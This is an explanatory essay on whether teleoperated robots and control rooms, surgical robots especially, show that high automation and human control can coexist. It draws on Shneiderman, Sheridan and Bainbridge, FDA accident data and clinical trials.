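# Teleoperated robots and control rooms as models for keeping people in control of AI

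## The claim that high automation and human control can go together

In teleoperation, a person directs a machine's movements from a distance. Surgeons operate through robotic arms, pilots at an Air Force base in Nevada fly drones in distant places, and staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory direct rovers on Mars. In a related arrangement, air traffic controllers and the ground crews of space missions work from control rooms, supervising machines that other people, or computers, steer from moment to moment.

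Human-centered AI is a school of design that takes teleoperated robots and control rooms as models for artificial intelligence. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) observes that machines are in charge in both popular dreams and popular nightmares about AI. He proposes instead that computers greatly amplify human abilities while people keep control, and he cites surgical robots, drones, rovers and control rooms as evidence that such machines already exist. How well these examples support his proposal depends on what "control" means in each case and on whether people can have the same kind of control over AI agents (AI models that pursue a task through many steps, using software tools, with limited human input), which Shneiderman discussed in 2026.

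### Ten levels of automation

The view that Shneiderman argues against came from research on teleoperation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors, and considered how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their work gave engineers a ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan restated in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens.

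| Level | What the computer does | In a home heating system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The resident switches the boiler on and off by hand |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The controller lists every possible setting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three settings that suit the weather |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 20 degrees |
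| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sets 20 degrees once the resident agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | It sets 20 degrees unless the resident objects within a minute |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sets 20 degrees and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It sets 20 degrees and keeps a log for anyone who looks |
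| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It sends a message about some changes and not others |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It sets the temperature whatever the resident does |

Each step up the scale reduces the person's role. By level 4 the computer has taken over the search for options, at level 6 the person keeps only a veto, and from level 8 the person may never learn what the computer did. A designer who reads the scale literally has to pick a point on a line between human control and automation. The US Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern, from 0, where a human driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself in every situation.

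The scale had critics long before Shneiderman. One was Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In a paper that year, he, Parasuraman and Wickens divided a task into stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In 2012 a report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

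### A chart with two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, plotted automation on the horizontal axis of a chart and human control on the vertical axis, so a design can score high on both. The thermostat is one of his simplest examples. A resident can read the current temperature and setting, change the setting, hear the boiler start and watch the thermometer rise. The thermostat then holds the new temperature without further attention. It provides more automation than a stove that someone must feed by hand, and it also gives the resident more control over the temperature.

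Shneiderman once taught the older view. *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), his slides for a National Academy of Sciences workshop, compares two editions of his textbook. In the 1986 edition he wrote of "balancing" automation and human control, and in the 2016 edition he changed "balancing" to "ensuring".

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for the upper right of the chart, where automation and human control are both high, though he says this holds "often, but not always". The lower right, with high automation and low human control, is for rapid action. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons must respond before anyone could intervene, so he demands careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. The upper left is for human mastery, as in riding a bicycle or playing the piano, which people do for the sake of doing it themselves. The lower left contains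 simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, and also land mines.

Two further regions mark the dangers of excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in switching it off. Two crashes killed 346 people. Under excessive human control, a machine lets people make deadly mistakes that it could have blocked. Safeguards against this include train systems that stop a driver from taking a curve too fast and aircraft interlocks that prevent reverse thrust until the plane's weight is on its wheels.

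Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with one product, the device that gives a hospital patient pain medication. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount and is low in both automation and human control. A machine that picks doses based on the time of day and body sensors is more automated, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. In the design with high human control and low automation, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout of six to ten minutes prevents an overdose. The design that is high in both keeps the trigger but uses machine learning to choose the size of the dose. It also includes an explanation for the patient of why limits exist, and a hospital control center that monitors hundreds of the devices.

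The last of these designs shows a problem with the chart, because software chooses the dose, a decision that the simpler trigger device left to the patient within limits. Shneiderman still rates human control as high, presumably because the patient decides when to ask for relief and gets a better result. That is a reasonable meaning of "control", but Sheridan and Verplank's scale concerns who makes a given decision. The thermostat raises the same problem. Switching the boiler sits near the top of their scale and choosing the temperature sits at the bottom, so the house as a whole looks high on both of Shneiderman's axes. Shneiderman (2022) divides tasks in this way himself in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, which splits driving into jobs such as choosing a route, parking, and responding to emergency vehicles, and assigns each a different mix of human and machine.

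So the two pictures conflict less than they seem to. A machine that takes over a decision leaves less for the person to decide, but in a whole system people can keep the decisions that matter to them and leave the rest to machines. Each real case still has to be examined to see whether people have kept the decisions that determine safety, because a system's position on the chart does not show this. The chart also has no units, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the things researchers still need to develop.

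### Steering and supervising

People can control an automated machine, such as the heating system, closely or loosely. A resident who is away for the winter could heat the house by teleoperation, watching a thermometer through a camera and switching the boiler on and off from a phone. Sheridan (1989) described teleoperation as extending human sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators, which here are the camera and the boiler switch.

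With a thermostat, the same resident moves to supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a computer controls the system from moment to moment. A company that looked after the heating of several hundred buildings might supervise it from a control center, a staffed room with shared displays, procedures and records.

Latency is the delay between an operator giving a command and seeing its effect, such as the seconds between tapping the phone and seeing the boiler light come on. If someone switched the boiler by hand from far away, an hour's delay would leave the house always too hot or too cold, but it would hardly matter if they only set the thermostat. Supervisory control therefore tolerates latency far better than direct steering does, but it leaves more decisions to the machine.

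Either way, the person needs situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The resident who reads 6 degrees on the phone has it only if they also understand that the boiler has stopped and foresee that the pipes may freeze overnight.

### Tele-bots and control centers

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman prefers the word "tele-bot" for a device that may be highly automated but that people control and do not treat as a partner. His examples include the da Vinci surgical robot, military drones and the Mars rovers. Many robot designers, by contrast, describe the machines they hope to build as teammates.

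One of his reasons is that computers are not legally or morally responsible for anything, and he expects that to remain so. Pilots of highly automated fighter jets still consider themselves in control of the plane and responsible for the mission. The US Air Force changed its term from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make this responsibility clear.

He also argues that designers who model computers on human teammates tend to neglect the strengths of computers, such as large databases, sensors that outdo human senses, and information-rich displays. One team building a rescue robot had it send text messages describing what its camera picked up, though the operators could have learned more in less time by watching the video.

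His remaining reason is human creativity. People make the discoveries and the art, however powerful their instruments, and people who can repair, adapt and extend a device improve it in ways its designers did not foresee.

The argument from responsibility shows who must answer for an accident, but not whether that person could have prevented it. A law can hold someone liable for a machine that moved too fast for them to stop. The argument from machine capabilities is sound advice about displays, but a single rescue robot is weak evidence for a general rule. Shneiderman has better support in a remark by Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, whose wider research had shown that people respond socially to computers. They concluded that robots "fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when they do not.

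Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that AI systems are now both tools and possible collaborators, since they can take the initiative and adapt to the person using them. But Xu considers critics' worry about losing human control valid, and insists that people keep leadership and final authority. Shneiderman agrees that people should decide, but the two disagree about whether it is still useful to call a machine that starts actions on its own an instrument.

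Shneiderman draws a similar contrast between control centers and what he calls assured autonomy, the hope that engineers can make a system safe enough to act alone. Instead of such assurances, he wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022). A good thermostat meets this standard because the resident can tell why the boiler is running, knows when it will stop, and can change the setting.

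For larger systems, Shneiderman says the interface should keep the important objects continuously in view and let the operator act quickly in small, reversible steps. The system should acknowledge each action, show progress and report completion. Audit trails, records of what the system did and when, let investigators reconstruct a failure, as flight data recorders do in aviation. He imagines regional centers that would one day manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and change road speeds with the weather.

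Feedback can help an operator while an accident is still avoidable, whereas an audit trail helps only afterward, by improving the next flight or the next version of the software. Much of aviation's progress has come from audit trails, but they give people control over a series of events and cannot change the outcome of the one recorded.

### Time frames of control

Shneiderman's most useful idea for judging real cases uses the same distinction. A machine may control what happens over milliseconds or minutes while people control what happens over hours or weeks. A thermostat manages the boiler from minute to minute, while the resident sets the temperature for the day and switches the system between heating and cooling once or twice a year.

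Aviation, in Shneiderman's account, has at least four such time frames:

- Every millisecond, automatic systems control the functions of the engines.
- Minute by minute, the pilots control the plane.
- Hour by hour, ground controllers and airline managers decide on speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan.
- Week by week, airline managers decide on maintenance, using recorded data about the engines of each plane and about all aircraft of the same design.

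He describes the Mars rovers in the same terms: they steer around obstacles themselves, while controllers on Earth choose where to explore.

In this sense, a system can be highly automated and under human control at once. The pilot decides where the plane goes and leaves the timing of fuel injection to the engine computer. But people who work in a slow time frame can only prevent harm that develops slowly. Maintenance staff can replace an engine that they see wearing out over months. If a fault destroys the engine in a second, they can only keep the same fault out of the next aircraft.

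Whether that is enough depends on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Shneiderman gives the example of trading algorithms that caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes. Market managers with adequate logs can often repair such damage, so control after the event is very useful there. Nobody can reverse a plane crash, so a claim that people control a system should state the time frame in which they have control and which harms they can prevent or undo within it.

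### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument from teleoperated machines and control rooms runs as follows:

1. These systems are highly automated.
2. People control them.
3. They are safe.
4. They are safe because people control them.
5. Engineers can build other AI systems the same way.

Evidence about automation has to cover what the machine does between human commands, and for how long. A robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements may be highly sophisticated and still do very little on its own. It shows that people can control sophisticated equipment, but it would be weak evidence that high automation and human control go together, because the robot is not highly automated.

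Human control depends on what the operator can see and change, and on whether a correction reaches the machine in time to limit the damage. Job titles and legal responsibility are not enough. The best evidence of control is a record of interventions, including the occasions when people noticed a problem too late or overrode a machine that was right.

Measuring safety requires a rate, such as deaths per flight or injuries per operation, and a comparison with whatever people would use instead. "Safety" also means different things in different cases. Losing a Mars rover would mean losing a great deal of money and scientific research, but it would injure nobody.

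The causal premise is the hardest to establish. Shneiderman himself traces reliability to technical practices such as testing and audit trails, safety to management that invites reports of failures and near misses, and trustworthiness to independent oversight by regulators, insurers and others. Commercial aviation has all of these as well as pilots, so we can't tell from a good safety record how much the pilots contributed. Better evidence would come from comparisons in which only the human role changes, or from accident files detailed enough to separate the failures that people caught from the ones they caused. Interlocks count against the premise because they make a system safer by taking a choice away from the person.

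Whether the model transfers to other AI depends on how closely that AI resembles the older machines in the ways that made them controllable, including speed, the number of machines per supervisor, the reversibility of mistakes, and predictability. Xu writes that traditional automation follows fixed rules and gives predictable output, while AI systems give probabilistic output and may change their behavior as they learn. A person can supervise a thermostat with little effort largely because it behaves the same way from day to day.

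### The ironies of automation

The most serious objection to the premise about human control comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined what happens to human operators when engineers automate an industrial plant or a flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that designers who regard the operator as unreliable will automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, with little thought given to whether those tasks add up to a job a person can do. She used *irony* to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses the term more specifically, for a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve.

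The operator of an automated plant still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is difficult because physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people learn and retain it through use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

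The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on minimal information. The automation has probably failed for a reason, so the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than ordinary operation.

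Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers may ask operators to keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

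Even a supervisor with perfect attention would have trouble judging whether the computer has decided well. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no one can check its decisions step by step as they happen. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and even that may not be possible if human judgment was inadequate for the task in the first place.

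Good automation can also hide faults. If a boiler is failing, its thermostat will run it longer each day to keep the room at 20 degrees. The resident, who looks only at the temperature, learns of the fault when the weather gets so cold that the boiler can no longer keep up. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect such compensation and to fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

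Shneiderman cites Bainbridge among the critics of autonomy, and takes from these critics the point that people work harder when they must monitor a machine whose next action they cannot foresee. The point is fair, but the operators in Bainbridge's paper were supervisors with displays, alarms and the authority to take over, much like those in the control center that Shneiderman recommends. Her argument therefore applies to the upper right of his chart as much as to the lower right. Comprehensible displays would ease some of the difficulties, especially the supervisor's ignorance of what the machine is doing, but they would not relieve the boredom of a job in which the machine is nearly always right. Xu lists reduced situation awareness and the loss of manual skills among the difficulties that AI may inherit from earlier automation.

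In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman himself names two "difficult questions" that remain: people can lose skills they may need when automation fails, and they can find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do. Two years later he adds fatigue, distraction and complacency, and proposes using AI to engage drivers, equipment operators and medical staff, alert them, and give them immediate feedback on their performance. He also expects training to accompany each increase in automation, and audit trails to show where people need retraining and systems need redesign.

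These proposals are sensible but modest given the size of the problem. He cites no trial of the alerts in that essay. An alert is another automatic system that someone has to trust, and Bainbridge, who favored alarms, warned that too many flashing lights confuse the people they should help. Feedback on performance works well for a driver who is actively steering, but there is very little performance to assess when a supervisor has had nothing to do for three hours.

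Bainbridge's own remedies are more demanding. Operators could run the process by hand for part of every shift or practice on simulators. Simulator training should emphasize general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. A plant that can stop cheaply and safely should shut itself down. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

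She allowed one exception to the decay of skill, for operators who deal with frequent alarms throughout the day and so get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. Her objection therefore applies least to a surgeon who guides every movement of the instruments, and most to a supervisor who almost never has to intervene.

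## Surgical robots with the surgeon in the room

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Surgeons used it in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The patient lies beneath the robot's arms while the surgeon sits at a console, normally in the same room, and assistants stay at the bedside.

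### From the hand to the instrument

Surgeons use the da Vinci for laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, working through small cuts with a camera and long, thin instruments. In ordinary laparoscopy, they hold the instruments themselves. A rigid instrument pivots where it enters the body, so the surgeon can tilt it in two directions, slide it in and out and turn it on its axis, but cannot bend its tip. The da Vinci's instruments can bend at a small wrist near the tip.

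At the console the surgeon sees a magnified three-dimensional picture of the operation and moves a pair of hand controls. As Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, the system translates the movements of the surgeon's hands, wrists and fingers into movements of the miniature instruments. Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, list two changes that the computer makes on the way:

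- Motion scaling shrinks the movement. At a ratio of three to one, for example, the surgeon moves a hand three centimeters to move the instrument one.
- Tremor filtering removes the small, rapid shaking of the hand and lets the slower, deliberate movement through.

The surgeon also controls the camera, which an assistant usually operates in ordinary laparoscopy. On earlier models, surgeons judged mainly by eye how hard they were pulling on tissue. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, offers force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel through the hand controls some of the resistance the instrument meets. This gives the surgeon more information without handing any decision to the machine. Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on September 8, 2026, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

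The da Vinci's most important automatic action is to stop. It monitors itself for faults and halts when it detects one it cannot correct. If the fault is recoverable, the team resets the system and continues. Otherwise, they must finish by ordinary laparoscopy or open surgery, or reschedule the operation.

These stops respond to faults in the device. They do not protect the patient from a surgeon's mistaken movement, because a working robot carries it out just as it would a correct one. In the reports they reviewed by hand, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 15 deaths during operations, five of which followed accidental cuts or punctures of organs. They suggest safety barriers that would keep the instruments out of certain parts of the body. Such barriers would make the da Vinci safer by limiting the surgeon's control, like the interlocks that Shneiderman recommends to prevent excessive human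 control.

Shneiderman lists the da Vinci as a tele-bot in his slides and quotes its maker's line that "Robots don't perform surgery." The line is accurate. The surgeon decides where to cut, how deep and when, and each of those decisions sits at the lowest level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer gives no help. The computer controls the motors from one millisecond to the next, but the surgeon supplies the commands continuously, much as a driver does with power steering, and few people would call a car with power steering highly automated. The da Vinci therefore supports Shneiderman's claim about human control but not his claim about high automation.

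### Levels of surgical autonomy

Some surgical robots do more on their own. For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older systems with new clearances. They sorted the robots on a five-level scale of autonomy, and none reached the top two levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes those two levels.

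| Level | Who does what | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under the surgeon's supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
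| 5. Full autonomy | The robot operates with no human involvement | 0 |

The da Vinci is at level 1. One of the three level 3 robots, the TSolution One, mills bone in knee and hip surgery. Its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Of the other two, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants.

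A bone-milling robot suits Shneiderman's argument better than the da Vinci does. The surgeon approves a plan that fixes where the robot will cut, and the robot makes the cuts. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, describes the same arrangement in laser eye surgery. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and then lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence.

Both operations suit automation because the target holds still. Bone is rigid, so a plan based on a scan still fits when cutting starts, and docking keeps the eye in place. A bowel or gallbladder changes shape whenever the surgeon pulls on it, which is probably partly why surgeons still make the cuts in those organs themselves, while machines have been milling bone for years.

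Researchers don't agree on the numbering. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, also from 2026, classes most commercial systems as level 0, meaning no autonomy, though most of the cleared robots that Lee and colleagues classed are at level 1. They disagree because a single number has to cover several different jobs. An international technical report on medical equipment, summarized in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, separates four: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. These resemble the stages into which Sheridan and his co-authors divided tasks in 2000. Describing bone milling by these jobs is more useful than calling it level 3 or level 4: the software generates the plan, the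 surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The bone-milling robot no longer fits this description. The surgeon's control also matters to regulation, because surgeons limit the risk of level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing what the machine is about to do. Lee and colleagues doubt that this review will be enough at higher levels. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, which already makes the surgeon's review an important safeguard.

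### What accident reports can show

The largest set of accident data on surgical robots is also old. Alemzadeh and colleagues used software to extract reports on robotic surgery from the FDA's public database of suspected device problems and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed more than 1.745 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

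Manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report, filed about 98 percent of the reports, and the rest were voluntary. Even so, dividing reported events by procedures does not give a reliable rate. This method gives a malfunction rate of 0.46 percent, but hospitals that published their own records averaged about 3 percent. Reported injuries and deaths came to 0.08 percent of procedures, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies was 2 percent. The number of procedures comes from the manufacturer and may be too high, which would make the calculated rates even lower.

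Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 procedures in 2013, from an average of about 550 between 2004 and 2011. But the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which may have prompted more people to report. Injuries and deaths together stayed fairly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

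The reports also cannot establish causes. Reporters attributed 43 of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's medical history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. They gave no usable explanation for the other 27. Device malfunctions were involved in 254 of 410 injury reports, but this does not show that machines cause most injuries, because the database exists to collect device problems and is less likely to include a surgeon's slip with a working instrument.

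Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52.2 death reports per 100,000 procedures, about nine times the rate of 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Operations in the first group are more complex, and surgeons used robots for them less often. Either difference could explain the higher rate, but the data cannot separate the two or show how the same patients would have fared without a robot.

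The reports are more informative about how surgeons lose control of the machine. Some of the main categories were:

- **Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient:** 1,557 reports, including 119 injuries and one death. The team usually had to interrupt the operation to find the pieces.
- **Electrical arcing and damaged instrument covers:** 1,111 reports and 193 injuries, such as burns.
- **Unintended operation:** 1,078 reports, 52 injuries and two deaths. This category ranges from instruments that moved without a command to instruments that failed to respond.
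- **System errors:** 536 reports, mostly of interrupted operations. Teams switched to ordinary surgery in 62 percent of these cases and reset the system in 43 percent, sometimes after trying both.

The last of these shows an advantage of having the surgeon in the room. If the robot stops for good, the patient is a few steps away and the team already knows another way to do the operation. This safeguard also depends on the people involved. In one case, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to ordinary surgery. The operation took longer, the gas holding the patient's abdomen open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame a combination of the broken part, poor training for such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision.

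*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still relies on this study as the most comprehensive source of accident data. Later work is narrower. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) found 31 complications since 2014 that needed treatment and that reports attributed to robotic staplers, but they did not know how often surgeons used the staplers. The main study's figures are a poor guide to today's risk, because surgeons now perform more da Vinci procedures worldwide in a single year than US surgeons performed in the 14 years it covers, and they use newer machines.

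### Trials against ordinary surgery

Randomized trials are a better test of safety because chance decides which patients get the robot. Geropoulos and colleagues reviewed trials across several kinds of surgery without pooling the results. In most of the trials, robotic operations took longer and cost more. The benefits to patients varied by type of operation.

Some of the largest trials of robotic surgery have been in rectal cancer, where surgeons work deep in a narrow pelvis. The ROLARR trial assigned 471 patients in ten countries to robotic or ordinary laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1 percent of robotic cases and 12.2 percent of laparoscopic cases, a difference that chance could explain. In both groups, 0.9 percent of patients died within 30 days, and the robotic operations took 51 minutes longer. The REAL trial in China had 1,240 patients and clearer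 results. Complications around the time of surgery affected 16.1 percent of robotic patients and 22.9 percent of laparoscopic patients. Cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6 percent of the robotic group, compared with 4.0 percent of the laparoscopic group. Overall survival was similar.

Pooling trials helps answer the question that ROLARR left open. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* cites a meta-analysis of 15 trials in which using the robot about halved the risk of switching to open surgery. The same analysis found no significant difference in leaks from the rejoined bowel, wound infections or several other complications.

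Results elsewhere are more mixed. In a trial of 203 patients with cancer of the esophagus, permanent paralysis of a nerve to the voice box was less common after robotic surgery, at 5.8 percent compared with 20 percent. In the RIVAL trial of 102 patients having groin hernia repair, the robot made no significant difference to pain, quality of life or hernia recurrence. The esophagus and the rectum are hard to reach, so better instruments can help more there than in a routine hernia repair.

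Some trials compare the robot with open surgery, which makes their results harder to interpret. *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer*, a 2026 review of eight trials with 647 patients in all, found that half the trials made this comparison. If patients in such a trial recover sooner after robotic surgery, the reason may be the smaller cuts, which ordinary laparoscopy also provides.

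The same problem arises with cervical cancer, this time with a harmful result. The FDA issued a safety warning after studies suggested worse cancer outcomes from robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancer (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023, *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*). The best-known evidence on cervical cancer is the LACC trial of 2018, in which patients did worse after minimally invasive hysterectomy than after open surgery. The trial is a strong warning about minimally invasive surgery for this cancer, but because only a small minority of those operations were robotic, it can't show whether the robot adds to the danger or reduces it.

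Together, the trials suggest that robotic surgery is about as safe as the alternatives for many operations and safer for a few. Because a surgeon controls the instruments in both arms of every trial, the trials measure only the effect of using the robot and cannot show whether human control makes the surgery safe.

### Gallbladders and the surgeon's training

Gallbladder removal is one of the most common operations, and serious mistakes are easy to make. The surgeon has to clip and cut the small duct leading from the gallbladder without damaging the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Surgeons using ordinary laparoscopy already do this with few injuries.

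Kalata and colleagues studied just over a million Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, who had their gallbladders removed between 2010 and 2019. About 25,000 of the operations were robotic. Patients had bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair after 0.7 percent of the robotic operations and 0.2 percent of the laparoscopic ones, adjusted for age, illness and other recorded differences. Overall complication rates were almost identical, at about 20.5 percent.

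The study was not randomized, so surgeons may have chosen the robot for different kinds of patients, perhaps saving it for difficult cases or using it on easy ones while they learned. The researchers tried to correct for this by using the share of gallbladder operations in each region that had been robotic the year before. A patient who lives where robots are popular is more likely to have a robotic operation, for reasons that should have little to do with the condition of her gallbladder. On this analysis the gap narrowed to 0.4 percent against 0.2 percent, or about one extra serious injury in every 500 operations.

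Training probably explains much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* found that, in data from the same decade, 87 percent of surgeons had performed fewer than ten of these robotic operations. Injuries declined with experience, but surgeons would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the laparoscopic rate. In Kalata's study, the injury rate was 1.1 percent at the hospitals that used the robot least and 0.6 percent at those that used it most.

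Later results also make a fundamental defect in the robot unlikely. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, reports major bile duct injuries in 0.0 to 0.1 percent of more than 4,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons. It also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than a million non-elective operations that found no significant difference in injury rates. These figures do not quite rule out a defect, because surgeons with good results are more likely to keep using the robot and to publish. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2025 study, still treats both training and the choice of patients as possible causes.

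The training explanation is the more troubling one for the argument about human control. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills when a machine took over their work. Here the surgeons still did the work and made every decision, but operating through a new machine made part of their experience less useful. If a machine depends entirely on its operator, patients bear the consequences while the operator learns to use it.

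### Robots that learn to operate

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, describe a robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself. They report that it completed the task without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and which it had not encountered in training. The hardware came from older da Vinci systems, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, so much the same arms can work with or without a surgeon's continuous control.

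The robot performed only the clipping and cutting part of the operation, a sequence of 17 steps according to *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025). The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the project page of *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, people deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

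Two AI models divide the work. One uses the camera images to produce an instruction in ordinary words, either the next step in the task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the instruction into movements. In one test the clip applier moved to clip both of the gallbladder's tubes at once, and a correction from the first model restricted it to one. Because the instructions are in plain language, a surgeon could give them too, and the researchers want people to be able to step in this way. The surgeon would supervise and correct the robot without moving the instruments.

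Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive for a new method but provides little evidence about rare failures. A robot that failed one time in four would still have about a 10 percent chance of completing eight in a row. Researchers would need about 1,500 consecutive operations without a bile duct injury to show with reasonable confidence that a robot's injury rate is below 0.2 percent, the rate for laparoscopy in Kalata's study.

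The robot moved more smoothly than a human surgeon but took longer on each task, Fierce Biotech reports. The university described the results as comparable to an expert's.

Living tissue is harder for robots to operate on because it bleeds and moves with the animal's breathing. The *SRT-H* robot still did well when its team added red dye to imitate blood, but the dye did not flow as blood does from a cut artery. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs with humanoid robots. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases kept shifting the points where the instruments entered the body.

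In September 2026, Yee and colleagues extended this work to live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four animals. An AI system trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms. The arms were fitted with standard instruments, including one that cuts tissue with an electric current. The system completed three of the four operations.

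The researchers describe this only as shared autonomy. A surgeon supervised, could take back control, and told the system when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The software was meant to recognize the phases itself, but this failed with the camera used in the live operations. The system could activate the cutting current only if several conditions held at once, one of which was an interlock the operator controlled. So the surgeon still decided whether to cut, and the system carried out the movements.

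Training the system first on recordings from rabbit cadavers did not change any of its decisions in the live animals. This is a reason for caution about the pig gallbladder results, although the two systems differ in many ways.

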